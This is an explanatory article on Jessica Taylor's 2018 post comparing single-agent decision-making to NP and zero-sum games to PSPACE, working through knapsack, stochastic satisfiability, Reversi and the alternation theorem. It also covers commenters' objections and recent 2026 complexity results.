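# Jessica Taylor's analogy of decision theory and zero-sum games to NP and PSPACE

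## The post and the complexity classes it uses

In the short online post *Decision theory and zero-sum game theory, NP and PSPACE* (2018), the researcher Jessica Taylor compared two kinds of choice with two classes of computational problem. Someone who pursues a goal alone needs to know only whether there exists a plan that is good enough. A player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, needs to know whether there exists a move such that, for all replies, there exists a further move, and so on until the player wins. The first question uses only "there exists", which is the standard form of a problem in the class NP, while the second alternates "there exists" with "for all", which is the standard form of a problem in PSPACE. Taylor suggested that the two kinds of choice also call for different modes of thinking.

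Taylor earned undergraduate and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, according to her user profile (jessicata). She is a former research fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. She wrote the post for her own blog and cross-posted it to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the post under 24 May 2018, with 58 points and 21 comments. Taylor thanks Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, for drawing her attention to the distinction between two cognitive modes, but not for the comparison with complexity classes.

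LessWrong's moderators curated the post, singling it out for all readers as they do with a small share of posts. The curator chose it because Taylor had taken a "fairly high-level and complicated intuition" and formalised parts of it by placing it within an established technical field. The curator also wanted exercises with clear-cut answers and an explanation of what the analogy implies for thought experiments the forum had already discussed. Another reader had learned noticeably more about NP from the post than from a complexity course that had just ended in an exam. One commenter doubted the NP half of the comparison and pointed instead to a then recent paper on supervising AI systems through debate, which uses the same classes, though Taylor's post does not discuss AI.

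### Expected utility and zero-sum games

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions. In the usual setting, which EA Forum's *Decision theory* describes, a person has several actions available, is uncertain about the state of the world, and knows what each action would lead to in each state. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of its utilities over the possible states *s*, with each state weighted by its probability:

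EU(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

Suppose a walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.4. Carrying an umbrella has utility 7 whether or not it rains. Going without one has utility 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A walker who maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella.

Taylor uses "decision theory" narrowly, to mean making decisions that maximise some objective function. Several commenters objected that the term normally refers to a more general task, working out what procedure an agent should use to compare actions. One of them would have preferred to call her two cases "adversarial" and "non-adversarial". The objection is fair as a point of usage, but it doesn't affect the comparison with NP, which is about maximising an objective function.

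In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' utilities add up to zero in every outcome, so one number describes the result for both. One player tries to maximize it and the other tries to minimize it. Poker between two people, with no house fee, is zero-sum if each cares only about the money and values every unit of it equally. The name "zero-sum" is a little misleading, as another commenter noted. Utilities have no natural zero point or unit, so adding 5 to every utility of one player changes none of that player's preferences, but the sum is no longer zero. These games are defined by the players' exactly opposed preferences.

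### Decision problems, P and NP

In complexity theory, a decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer for each input, rather than a choice that an agent faces. For example, "Does this road map contain a route from the first marked town to the second?" is a decision problem whose inputs are all the possible maps. An agent's choice becomes a decision problem only when it is rephrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether any available action has an expected utility of at least 7.

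Computer scientists sort such problems by how the resources needed to answer them grow with the size of the input, *n*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The class P consists of the decision problems that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The road-map question is in P. An algorithm can mark the first town, then repeatedly mark every town with a direct road from a marked town until it finds no new ones. The answer is "yes" if the second town is marked. Each town is marked only once, so the number of steps stays modest even on a large map.

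The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP with an everyday example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). An employee of Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, which mathematicians call a clique. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But given a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs almost instantly. A list that passes this check is called a witness, because it proves that the answer to "Is there such a clique?" is "yes". NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a witness of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and it includes many easy problems too.

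With the group size fixed at 300, as in the example, trying every group among *n* users takes on the order of *n*³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but too slow to be useful. Theorists regard the clique problem as hard in its general form, where the required group size is part of the input.

That general problem is also complete for NP. A problem is complete for a class if it lies in the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated to it. Fortnow says tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way. They include colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, and planning a shortest tour through a list of cities. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield one for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class.

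The definition of NP requires a witness only for "yes" answers. If Facebook contains no clique of 300, there is no obvious short proof of that. The class co-NP contains the decision problems in which every "no" has a short proof. For example, a wedding planner with a fixed set of tables and a list of pairs of guests who do not get on might ask whether every seating plan puts at least one of those pairs at the same table. A single plan that separates every pair proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a general way to prove a "yes" that is both short and quick to check.

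### Circuits, quantifiers and PSPACE

Taylor writes both of her general forms with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that works on the values true and false. An AND gate outputs true if both of its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit *f* with inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ passes them through such gates to one final output. In front of the circuit stand quantifiers, one for each variable: ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all". The general NP problem is then

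∃*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … ∃*x*ₙ *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

or in words, whether some setting of the inputs makes the circuit output true. The clique problem fits if each user gets one variable, true for "in the group" and false for "out". The circuit checks that the group is large enough and that no two of its members are strangers. Any other NP problem fits in the same way, because a polynomial-time check of a witness can always be wired up as a circuit of polynomial size. With ∀ in place of every ∃, the same expression is the general form for co-NP.

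PSPACE is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such an algorithm can run for exponentially many steps because it can reuse memory, which it cannot do with time. For example, a counter of 100 binary digits runs through 2¹⁰⁰ values before it repeats.

Sliding-block puzzles are a familiar example. The question is whether a player can turn one arrangement of blocks in a crowded tray into another by sliding them. The shortest solution may be exponentially long, so a list of the moves can't serve as a short witness, but an algorithm can still answer the question with little memory. To check whether arrangement A can become arrangement B within 2ᵏ moves, it tries every halfway arrangement M in turn. For each one, it checks whether A can become M within half as many moves, then reuses the same memory to check whether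 M can become B in the other half. It splits each half in the same way until only single moves remain. At any moment the algorithm has to store just one halfway arrangement for each of the *k* levels, and a *k* of polynomial size is enough to cover every arrangement of the tray.

That procedure already has the quantifiers of a PSPACE problem in it: there exists a halfway point such that, for both of the halves, there exists a further halfway point, and so on down. Taylor's general form has the same alternation, with the circuit's inputs divided between two sides:

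∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … ∃*x*ₙ ∀*y*ₙ *f*(*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)

She reads it as a game in which an opponent sets the *y*'s. The sliding-block puzzles have no opponent, which is a reason not to read the correspondence too strictly. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that sorts games by number of players lists these puzzles as one-player games and as PSPACE-complete. Some simulations with no players are also PSPACE-complete. A lone planner's problem therefore belongs in NP only if a good plan is short enough to write down and quick enough to check.

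### What is proved about the classes

The three main classes are nested: P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE. Every problem in P is in NP because a checker that can solve the problem itself can ignore the witness. Every problem in NP is in PSPACE because an algorithm can try all witnesses one at a time, reusing the same memory for each. co-NP is in PSPACE for the same reason.

As of early December 2026, there is no published proof that NP and PSPACE are different, although most complexity theorists expect that they are. If the two classes were equal, every winning position in a game of the kind Taylor describes would have a short witness, and the formal contrast between her two cases would disappear. A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the question, because NP could differ from P and still equal PSPACE.

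The date matters because AI systems resolved many old problems in complexity theory in autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow wrote that the release, if the proofs held up, was more progress in his field in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that none of it brought P versus NP any closer.

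Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a more relevant result from 23 November, when Anthropic and then, later the same day, OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Algebraic circuits add and multiply numbers instead of combining truth values. The theorem is that no such circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent, a sum of products over the entries of a square table of numbers. Theorists had regarded this since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. But algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) states that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include NP and PSPACE.

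Experts disagree about how near a proof of P ≠ NP is. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, since it would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm and there are no good approaches. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". He was moved most by an AI proof of a lower bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication, a problem he had never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP. Fortnow's argument is strong as an account of current methods but weaker as a forecast. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP used almost none of the algebraic geometry that researchers in an established programme had hoped would lead to a proof, so the lack of a promising approach one month may not be strong evidence that there will be none the next.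 Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson mentions a proof that separates NP from PSPACE.

All of these classes describe how the resources a problem requires in the worst case grow with the size of the input. A problem is outside P if no algorithm answers all of its inputs within a polynomial number of steps. This doesn't make any particular input hard, since its answer is just "yes" or "no" and a program could have stored it in advance. Many inputs are also manageable in practice. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that there are now great tools for many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and treats a proof of completeness as a reason to try other approaches where an earlier generation gave up. A problem in P, on the other hand, may have no practical algorithm. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

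"NP-complete" also does not mean "takes exponential time", and a result from October 2026 made that common gloss harder to defend. 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of many conditions on three variables each. Many researchers had used the working hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every *c* > 0, though still faster than any polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the speedup does not extend to all of NP. The best algorithms for the shortest-tour problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the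 new algorithm is no longer faster.

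## One decision-maker: maximising as an NP problem

The lone agent's problem in *Decision theory and zero-sum game theory, NP and PSPACE* is the knapsack problem. Each of several items has a whole-number value and weight. The question is whether some selection of them weighs less than a given limit and is worth at least a given amount. Suppose the total weight must be less than 8 and there are three items:

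| Item | Value | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 3 |

A value of at least 12 is possible, and {B, C} is a witness, since it weighs 7 and is worth 13. A value of at least 14 is not possible. A and C would be worth 16, but they weigh 8, which is over the limit. A and B weigh 9 and all three weigh 12, so those selections are also too heavy. Every other selection is worth 13 or less. Packing the most valuable item first doesn't work here, because A is worth only 10 and leaves no room for anything else.

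Proving the "no" meant checking every selection, whereas a single selection was enough to prove the "yes". Three items allow only 2³ = 8 selections, but 60 items allow more than 10¹⁸. The knapsack problem is one of the easier NP-complete problems. When the weights are small numbers, a table of the best value for each weight limit solves it quickly. The hard inputs have weights and values with many digits.

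To put the problem into Taylor's general form, give each item a variable that is true if the agent packs it. The circuit *f* adds up the weights and values of the packed items in binary, compares the totals with the two limits, and outputs true if both tests succeed. It stays small because it only has to add up one selection, whichever one its inputs describe. With three items and a required value of 12, the question becomes

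∃*x*_A ∃*x*_B ∃*x*_C *f*(*x*_A, *x*_B, *x*_C)

and *f* is true only when *x*_A is false and the other two are true. Taylor remarks that in problems of this all-∃ form "all optimization is in the same direction". One consequence is that the order of the quantifiers makes no difference. The agent can settle every variable before acting, since nothing happens between one choice and the next.

A yes-or-no answer is not yet a plan, but a solver for yes-or-no questions can also find the plan, one item at a time. In the example, the solver has already confirmed that a value of 12 is possible. The agent then asks:

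- Does some solution include A? Packing A would leave a weight of less than 3 for the rest, which must be worth at least 2. Neither B nor C is light enough, so the answer is "no" and the agent discards A.
- Does some solution without A include B? Packing B leaves a weight of less than 4 and a required value of 5. C fits, so the answer is "yes" and the agent packs B.
- Does some solution with B and without A include C? It does, and the plan is {B, C}.

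Each of these questions is a smaller knapsack problem, so the same solver can answer it. For any circuit with *n* inputs, the agent can fix the variables one at a time in this way with at most *n* + 1 questions, so finding a plan is not much harder than finding out whether one exists.

Finding out whether a satisfying setting of the variables exists can still take a very long time, even with methods that are faster than trying every setting. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows as the *n*th power of the golden ratio, about 1.618, where *n* is the number of variables. For 100 variables, that power is about 8 × 10²⁰, compared with 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible settings.

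### Proving that nothing does better

An agent who maximises expected utility wants the best action, but a threshold question requires only a good enough one. A commenter on the post based the main objection to the NP half on this difference. The commenter could not see what witness would let someone confirm that a reported action has the highest expected utility without repeating the whole computation over all possible actions. In the knapsack example, {B, C} proves that 13 is attainable but does not show that 14 is unattainable.

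Taylor replied that a solver for NP problems is enough to find the maximum. The agent asks whether any action reaches some middling expected utility *k*, then raises or lowers *k* according to the answer, halving the remaining range each time. The three items are worth 23 in total, so the best value lies between 0 and 23:

| Is this value possible? | Answer | Remaining range |
| --- | --- | --- |
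| at least 12 | yes | 12 to 23 |
| at least 18 | no | 12 to 17 |
| at least 15 | no | 12 to 14 |
| at least 13 | yes | 13 to 14 |
| at least 14 | no | 13 |

Three more questions, one per item, then determine the selection. The method needs few questions even for large numbers, since a range of 2¹⁰⁰ possible values takes only 100. Expected utilities may not be whole numbers, so in general the search stops once the range is narrower than a chosen margin of error. With utilities from 0 to 10 and a margin of 0.001, that takes 14 questions.

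Taylor agreed, however, that this does not prove that a particular sequence of actions has the highest expected utility. The solver's "yes" to 13 comes with a witness, but its "no" to 14, in the last row of the table, does not, so an outsider has to trust the solver or repeat its work.

The question "Does some action reach at least *k*?" is in NP. "Does no action do better than this one?" is in co-NP, because a single better action would prove that the answer is "no". Finding the maximum takes polynomially many NP questions. Strict maximisation does not have the pure ∃ form, because the claim that an action is optimal starts with "for all", even though this quantifier ranges over the agent's own alternatives and there is no opponent.

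The objection is right about proof, but it only slightly weakens the comparison as a guide to difficulty. If a polynomial-time algorithm for NP problems existed, an agent could run it on each threshold question and find the maximum in polynomial time. An algorithm that finds the maximum also answers every threshold question, so either both tasks are easy or neither is. The objection matters mainly when one party does the maximising and another has to rely on the result.

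### When a plan is hard to score

Taylor's reply assumed that an algorithm can compute an action's expected utility in polynomial time. Another commenter questioned that assumption, writing that many people would accept "What move should I open with in Reversi?" as a problem in decision theory, even though nobody can quickly work out how good an opening move in that board game is. The same is true of many choices outside games.

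Chance can make scoring hard even without an opponent. The expected utility of carrying an umbrella is a sum over two states, rain and no rain. If the outcome depends on *m* separate chance events, there are 2ᵐ states, so 30 events give over a billion. Sometimes the sum can be computed without going through every state. When the values of the items in a knapsack are uncertain, the expected value of the total is the sum of the items' expected values, so the problem is no harder than when the values are known.

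In other cases the events interact and no such shortcut is known. Feigenbaum's (1998) survey of games in complexity theory, *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, gives the example of graph reliability, the probability that a working path remains when each link in a network may fail. Suppose a courier has to get from S to T along five one-way roads, S→X, S→Y, X→Y, X→T and Y→T, and each road floods with probability ½. Calculating the courier's chance amounts to counting the patterns of open and flooded roads that leave a route. There are 15 such patterns out of 32, so the chance is 15/32, or about 0.47.

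Suppose the courier can flood-proof one road in advance. Protecting S→X raises the chance to 22/32, or about 0.69, the highest that protecting any single road can achieve. The question "Can some choice of roads to protect bring the chance to at least ⅔?" therefore has a short witness, the list of protected roads. But checking the witness means counting patterns again, and with 60 roads there are over 10¹⁸ of them.

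Questions of this kind belong to the class NP^PP. PP contains the problems of deciding whether at least half of the possible results of many coin tosses pass a quick test. NP^PP is the version of NP in which the procedure that checks a witness can use a solver for PP problems. The general problem of deciding whether some short plan succeeds with at least a given probability is complete for NP^PP.

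Counting is a large step up from checking. *Computational Complexity* cites Toda's theorem that counting can be used to solve every problem in the polynomial-time hierarchy, which contains all the problems with a fixed number of switches between ∃ and ∀. So computing the expected utility of a single plan can be at least as hard as deciding who wins a two-player game that always ends after ten moves. Theorists haven't found a polynomial-time method of counting or proved that none exists.

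An estimate is enough for many practical purposes. The courier can simulate about 18,500 random flood patterns to estimate the chance of success to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, however many roads there are. A checker who can use randomness and accepts a small error can therefore still test a short plan quickly, which brings the problem back close to NP. Simulation is much less useful when the result depends on a very rare event with enormous stakes, because the sample may not contain that event.

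### Games against nature

Unlike the courier, who chose once and then waited, most agents act, see what happens, and act again. Papadimitriou (1985), in *Games against nature*, studied problems in which choices alternate with chance events. As Feigenbaum describes the model, one player chooses moves, the other only tosses fair coins, and a polynomial-time referee reads the record of the game and decides whether the first player has won. The question is whether the first player can win with probability at least ½.

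The standard version is stochastic satisfiability, or SSAT. It has a formula of the same kind as 3-SAT, but the agent sets only every other variable and a coin sets the rest. With R for a random variable, a small example is

∃*x*₁ R*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (*x*₂ or *x*₃) and (not *x*₂ or not *x*₃)

The last two conditions together require *x*₃ to differ from *x*₂. An agent who makes *x*₁ true, watches the coin set *x*₂ and then gives *x*₃ the opposite value succeeds every time. If *x*₁ is false, the formula fails whenever the coin makes *x*₂ false, so the best chance is ½. An agent who has to fix *x*₃ before the toss can't do better than ½ either.

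The agent therefore needs a policy, a rule that gives a move for every situation that can arise. A policy can be too long to serve as a short witness. A choice after 30 coin tosses may have to depend on all of them, and a table with an entry for each sequence of tosses has over a billion rows.

Papadimitriou proved that games against nature capture exactly the problems in PSPACE. An algorithm can solve them with little memory by exploring the possible games one at a time and reusing the memory from each finished branch. It works backwards from the end, taking the larger value at each of the agent's choices and the average at each coin flip.

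A short argument shows the other direction, that these problems are as hard as anything in PSPACE. If coin tosses set the opponent's variables in Taylor's two-player form, the agent can be certain of success only with a policy that works for every sequence of tosses, and such a policy would beat any opponent. Requiring one more coin to land heads halves every chance of success, so the agent can reach a threshold of ½ only if its original chance was 1. In Feigenbaum's words, playing against nature is "just as hard" as playing against an evenly matched opponent.

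This argument depends on the difference between a chance of exactly 1 and one slightly below it. A later theorem shows that accepting a small error does not avoid the difficulty in general, although it did for the courier, who simulated floods. Feigenbaum's survey derives the theorem from work by Lund and colleagues and by Shamir. For any ε below 1, every problem in PSPACE can be translated into SSAT so that a "yes" becomes a chance of success of 1 and a "no" becomes a chance below 2 to the power −*n*^ε, where *n* is the number of variables. With 100 variables and ε = ½, the chance for a "no" is less than one in a thousand. Even telling a sure thing from a near-hopeless case is therefore PSPACE-hard. One commenter on Taylor's post had this theorem in mind when pointing out that a game against nature is PSPACE-complete.

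The hardness does not depend on artificial formulas either. Papadimitriou defined a variant of the courier's problem in which roads fail during the journey, with probabilities that depend on where the courier is at the time. Deciding whether some policy reaches T with probability at least ½ is PSPACE-complete.

This is a more serious difficulty for Taylor's comparison than the one about proving optimality. The agent has no opponent, a clear objective and a modest number of moves, yet the problem belongs in the same complexity class as the two-player games. One way to avoid this is to consider only policies short enough to write down, such as "take the open road that leads closest to T". The policy can then serve as the witness, which puts the question back in NP^PP. The best short policy may do much worse than the best policy of any length, but no agent could have written the longer one down.

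### Plans that are too long to write down

A problem with no chance events can also fall outside NP if the plan takes too many steps. The MIT lecture slides *Complexity of Games & Puzzles* classify games by the number of players and by whether the number of moves is polynomially bounded. One-player puzzles with such a bound are in NP, since the list of moves is a short witness. Without the bound, they can be PSPACE-complete, as sliding-block puzzles are.

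Taylor wrote that an agent without opponents can plan on "arbitrarily long time scales". This fits the NP comparison if it refers to years, but not if the number of separate steps grows exponentially. A plan to plant an orchard and prune it every winter covers decades in one sentence. Even so, a long plan with a short description can be hard to check. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves with 64 discs, and a rule of a few lines generates them all. A person can accept the rule at once given a mathematical proof that it works, but would never finish checking it by playing out the moves.

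### The name "decision theory"

In all of these problems, the agent is assumed to maximise expected utility. Several commenters preferred to keep "decision theory" for the study of how to choose. In their usage, someone who works out whether to take an umbrella is applying a decision theory rather than doing decision theory. One of them suggested "decision making" or "positive sum game theory" for Taylor's first case, but thought the name probably didn't matter much. The commenter who proposed "adversarial" and "non-adversarial" also offered "rival" and "non-rival".

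"Decision making" is the safest of these labels. "Positive sum game theory" suggests other players, but Taylor's first case has none. "Non-adversarial" is accurate, but it also covers games against nature, which are not in NP unless NP equals PSPACE.

The complaint also has some mathematical basis, because the rule for comparing actions affects the complexity class. If the courier judges each plan by its worst case instead of its average, the question becomes whether there exists a plan such that, for all flood patterns, a route survives. That question has one switch from ∃ to ∀ and needs no counting. A commenter made a similar distinction in statistics between Bayesians, who look for the best response to a given probability distribution over the states of nature, and frequentists, who want guarantees that hold in every state of nature.

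## Zero-sum games as a PSPACE problem, and planning against an opponent

*Decision theory and zero-sum game theory, NP and PSPACE* discusses Reversi, also known as Othello, in its second half. Two players take turns placing pieces on a grid. Each new piece must trap a straight line of the opponent's pieces between itself and another piece of the player's colour, and the trapped pieces then change colour. A player with no such move passes, and whoever has more pieces at the end wins. Taylor asks whether the light player has a policy that guarantees a win from a given position on a square board of any size.

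*Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) studies checkers on an *N* × *N* board because an ordinary 8 × 8 board has only finitely many positions, and a program could in principle store the answer for each one.

### Searching every game with little memory

The standard method is minimax search, which works backwards from finished games. On light's turn, a position is won for light if at least one move leads to a position that is won for light. On dark's turn, every move must lead to such a position.

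A computer can do this by backtracking. It plays one game to the end, records the result, takes back the last move and tries another. Once it has tried every move from a position, it saves the result for that position and erases the rest of its work there, so it only has to store the boards in the current line of play. An 8 × 8 game starts with four pieces and each move fills a square, so a line has at most 60 moves. The computer therefore stores at most 61 boards of 64 squares each, or 3,904 squares. On an *n* × *n* board, it stores fewer than *n*⁴ squares.

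The Chessprogramming wiki cites Victor Allis's estimate of about 10⁵⁸ for the size of the 8 × 8 game tree. At a billion games a second, a search of that size would take more than 10⁴¹ years. Much of the work is repeated, because different orders of moves often lead to the same board, and a search that doesn't store its verdicts has to evaluate that board again each time. Storing them in a table would save most of that time, but the table could need up to 10²⁸ entries, since Allis put the number of legal positions at no more than 10²⁸.

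A complete winning policy can also be far too long to write down. But Taylor notes that winning the game is not much harder than deciding whether a winning policy exists. On each turn, the player checks which legal moves lead to a won position and plays one of them. The agent with the knapsack could consult a solver in advance and then act, whereas a Reversi player has to consult it again after each of the opponent's replies.

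Backtracking proves that the problem is in PSPACE, but not that it is PSPACE-hard. Iwata and Kasai (1994) proved that it is in *The Othello game on an n × n board is PSPACE-complete*, by translating another game, Geography, into Reversi. In the children's version of Geography, players take turns naming places, each beginning with the last letter of the one before. In the general version, they take turns moving a token along the arrows of a diagram, never returning to a point, and a player who cannot move loses.

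Demaine, Heroor and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, sketch how to translate Geography into Reversi. Long lines of white pieces stand for the arrows, and black flips them while travelling along the route. Black chooses the way at some junctions and white at others. If black reaches the columns at the right-hand edge, black captures the bottom corner and then a large white region, which decides the game. A player who leaves the route is exposed to threats elsewhere on the board. A fast algorithm for Reversi positions could therefore be used to solve Geography and every other problem in PSPACE quickly.

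Such positions are unlikely to arise in real games. The theorem also doesn't cover the standard opening, which is a single position for each board size. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the second player can force a win on the 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 boards.

### Formulas as games

Taylor's general form for PSPACE is a game with the board taken away. The player who sets the *x*'s wants *f* to be true, the opponent wants it to be false, and they move in the order in which the variables appear. Take a small case, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

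*f* = (*x*₁ or *y*₁) and (*x*₂ differs from *y*₁)

The formula ∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ *f* is true. To see this, list what the last move can achieve in each situation:

| *x*₁ | *y*₁ | Winning choice of *x*₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

Setting *x*₁ to 0 loses if the opponent answers with 0. Setting it to 1 leaves a winning choice of *x*₂ after either answer, so the winning policy is *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = not *y*₁.

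Moving one quantifier, without changing the circuit, gives ∃*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₁ *f*. This formula is false because the player has to fix *x*₂ before seeing *y*₁, and the opponent can then copy *x*₂. If the player controlled all three variables, they could easily satisfy *f*, for instance with *x*₁ = 1, *y*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. Slides from UMass Amherst show the same effect with two variables: every *x* has a *y* that differs from it, but no *x* differs from every *y*.

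In the losing version, copying *x*₂ is a winning policy for the opponent. These games have no draws, so one side always has a winning policy. Swapping every ∃ with ∀ and reversing the output of *f* turns "Can this player win?" into the same question about the opponent. PSPACE therefore lacks the asymmetry between NP and co-NP, where a "yes" has a short proof but a "no" may not.

### The alternation theorem

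Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981), in *Alternation*, proved that games and PSPACE match exactly. They studied an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. At an existential branch it accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch it accepts only if all of them do. The problems this machine can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

Fortnow restates the theorem as a game. Two players take turns writing bits for a polynomial number of steps, then a fixed polynomial-time judge reads the bits to pick the winner. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete. The correspondence between zero-sum games and PSPACE therefore requires a game that ends after polynomially many moves, players who see everything, and a winner that can be determined in polynomial time.

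Backtracking shows that such games are in PSPACE. It is more surprising that any problem in PSPACE can be turned into such a game, because many of them have no opponent. For example, the halving method for sliding-block puzzles becomes a game if a claimant names each halfway arrangement and a challenger picks which half to dispute. When one move is left, a judge checks whether it is legal. If the original claim is true, the claimant can always name an arrangement halfway along a solution. If it is false, at least one half is false in every round, and the challenger can keep picking a false half.

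### What changes the class

Changing any of these conditions can change the complexity class, for example to one of the larger classes EXP and NEXP. EXP contains the decision problems solvable in exponential time. NEXP contains those in which every "yes" has a witness that can be checked in exponential time, though the witness itself may be exponentially long.

| Kind of zero-sum game | Example | Class |
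| --- | --- | --- |
| All moves visible, polynomial length | *n* × *n* Reversi | PSPACE |
| Payoffs listed in full for every pair of policies | Guarding one of two gates | P |
| All moves visible, no polynomial limit on length | *n* × *n* chess or checkers | EXP |
| Hidden information, players remember all they have seen and done | Two-player poker | EXP |
| Hidden information, one side forgets or consists of teammates who cannot communicate | Colouring a map in separate rooms | NEXP |

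The classes describe each kind of game in general, and a particular game may be easier.

In the gate example, a defender can watch only one of two gates. An attack on an unguarded gate causes a loss of 3 at A or 1 at B, and an attack on a guarded gate causes no loss. Always guarding A limits the loss to 1. Guarding A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼ limits the expected loss to 0.75, whichever gate the attacker chooses. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds the best probabilities. Roughgarden notes in *Computing Equilibria* (2009) that linear programming solves any two-player zero-sum game efficiently when the payoffs are listed.

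Reversi could also be written as a payoff table, but the table would be astronomically large because it would need a row for every possible policy. A short program might still compute any single entry. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2005) studies tables of this kind. Computing the exact value of the game is EXP-hard, but a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with access to an NP solver can construct approximately optimal strategies. A conflict in which both sides choose once, at the same time, can therefore be much closer to NP than to PSPACE if a small error is acceptable.

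Chess and checkers pieces can move back and forth, so a game may last exponentially many turns. An algorithm can still find the winner in exponential time by listing all the positions, marking those that are already won, and then repeatedly marking those from which a player can force a marked one. Robson proved in 1984 that checkers on an *N* × *N* board is EXP-complete, and since EXP is known to be larger than P, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. According to Fortnow, a polynomial limit on the number of turns would bring the problem back to PSPACE. If no position may occur twice, unbounded games become complete for exponential space, a class that contains EXP, according to Demaine's *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014).

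With hidden information, players need to randomise, as the gate example shows. Feigenbaum reports that the complexity of deciding whether the game's exact value reaches a threshold is then EXP, provided that both players remember everything they have seen and done. A commenter on Taylor's post had learned the same result from Scott Aaronson. The result depends on letting the players randomise. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) studies games in which one player must commit to a single policy without randomising. The complexity is NEXP if the game includes chance events, and PSPACE if it does not and that player has perfect recall.

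Games with teammates who cannot communicate are harder still to solve. Li and colleagues illustrate why with map colouring. An opponent picks two countries, possibly the same one twice, and shows one to each of two teammates in separate rooms. Each teammate names one of three colours. They lose if they were shown the same country and named different colours, or if they were shown neighbours and named the same colour. They can be sure of winning only if they agree beforehand on a correct colouring of the whole map. If a short program describes a map with exponentially many countries, that colouring is an exponentially long witness, which places the problem in NEXP. A single player who forgets is in the same position as the two teammates.

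The teammates would need a correct colouring to win this game with certainty even if the two countries were drawn at random rather than chosen by a clever opponent. So the largest class in the table can arise without any conflict.

### Predicting the opponent

A commenter on the post observed that a zero-sum game against an opponent one can simulate perfectly is in NP. If the opponent in the small formula always copies *x*₁, then *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 is a complete plan, and anyone can check it by filling in *y*₁ = 1. In general, the player's moves form the witness, and the checker works out the opponent's replies.

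This requires an opponent whose replies are both certain and quick to compute. The commenter thought that people usually have only reasonable beliefs about an opponent, which would put most real conflicts in the same grey zone as reliability engineering. In Li and colleagues' formal version of this point, a known opponent turns the game into a one-player game, and an opponent who randomises in a known way is indistinguishable from nature. Probabilistic beliefs about an opponent therefore make the problem a game against nature, which brings it back to PSPACE.

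Another reader asked why zero-sum games were not just a special case of decision theory, with pessimistic assumptions about some variables. Taylor replied that an opponent with opposite values adds a component whose behavior is "approximately as hard to compute" as the solution to the whole problem. The reader, who had misread PSPACE as P, withdrew most of the objection but still held that competitive decisions were a special case.

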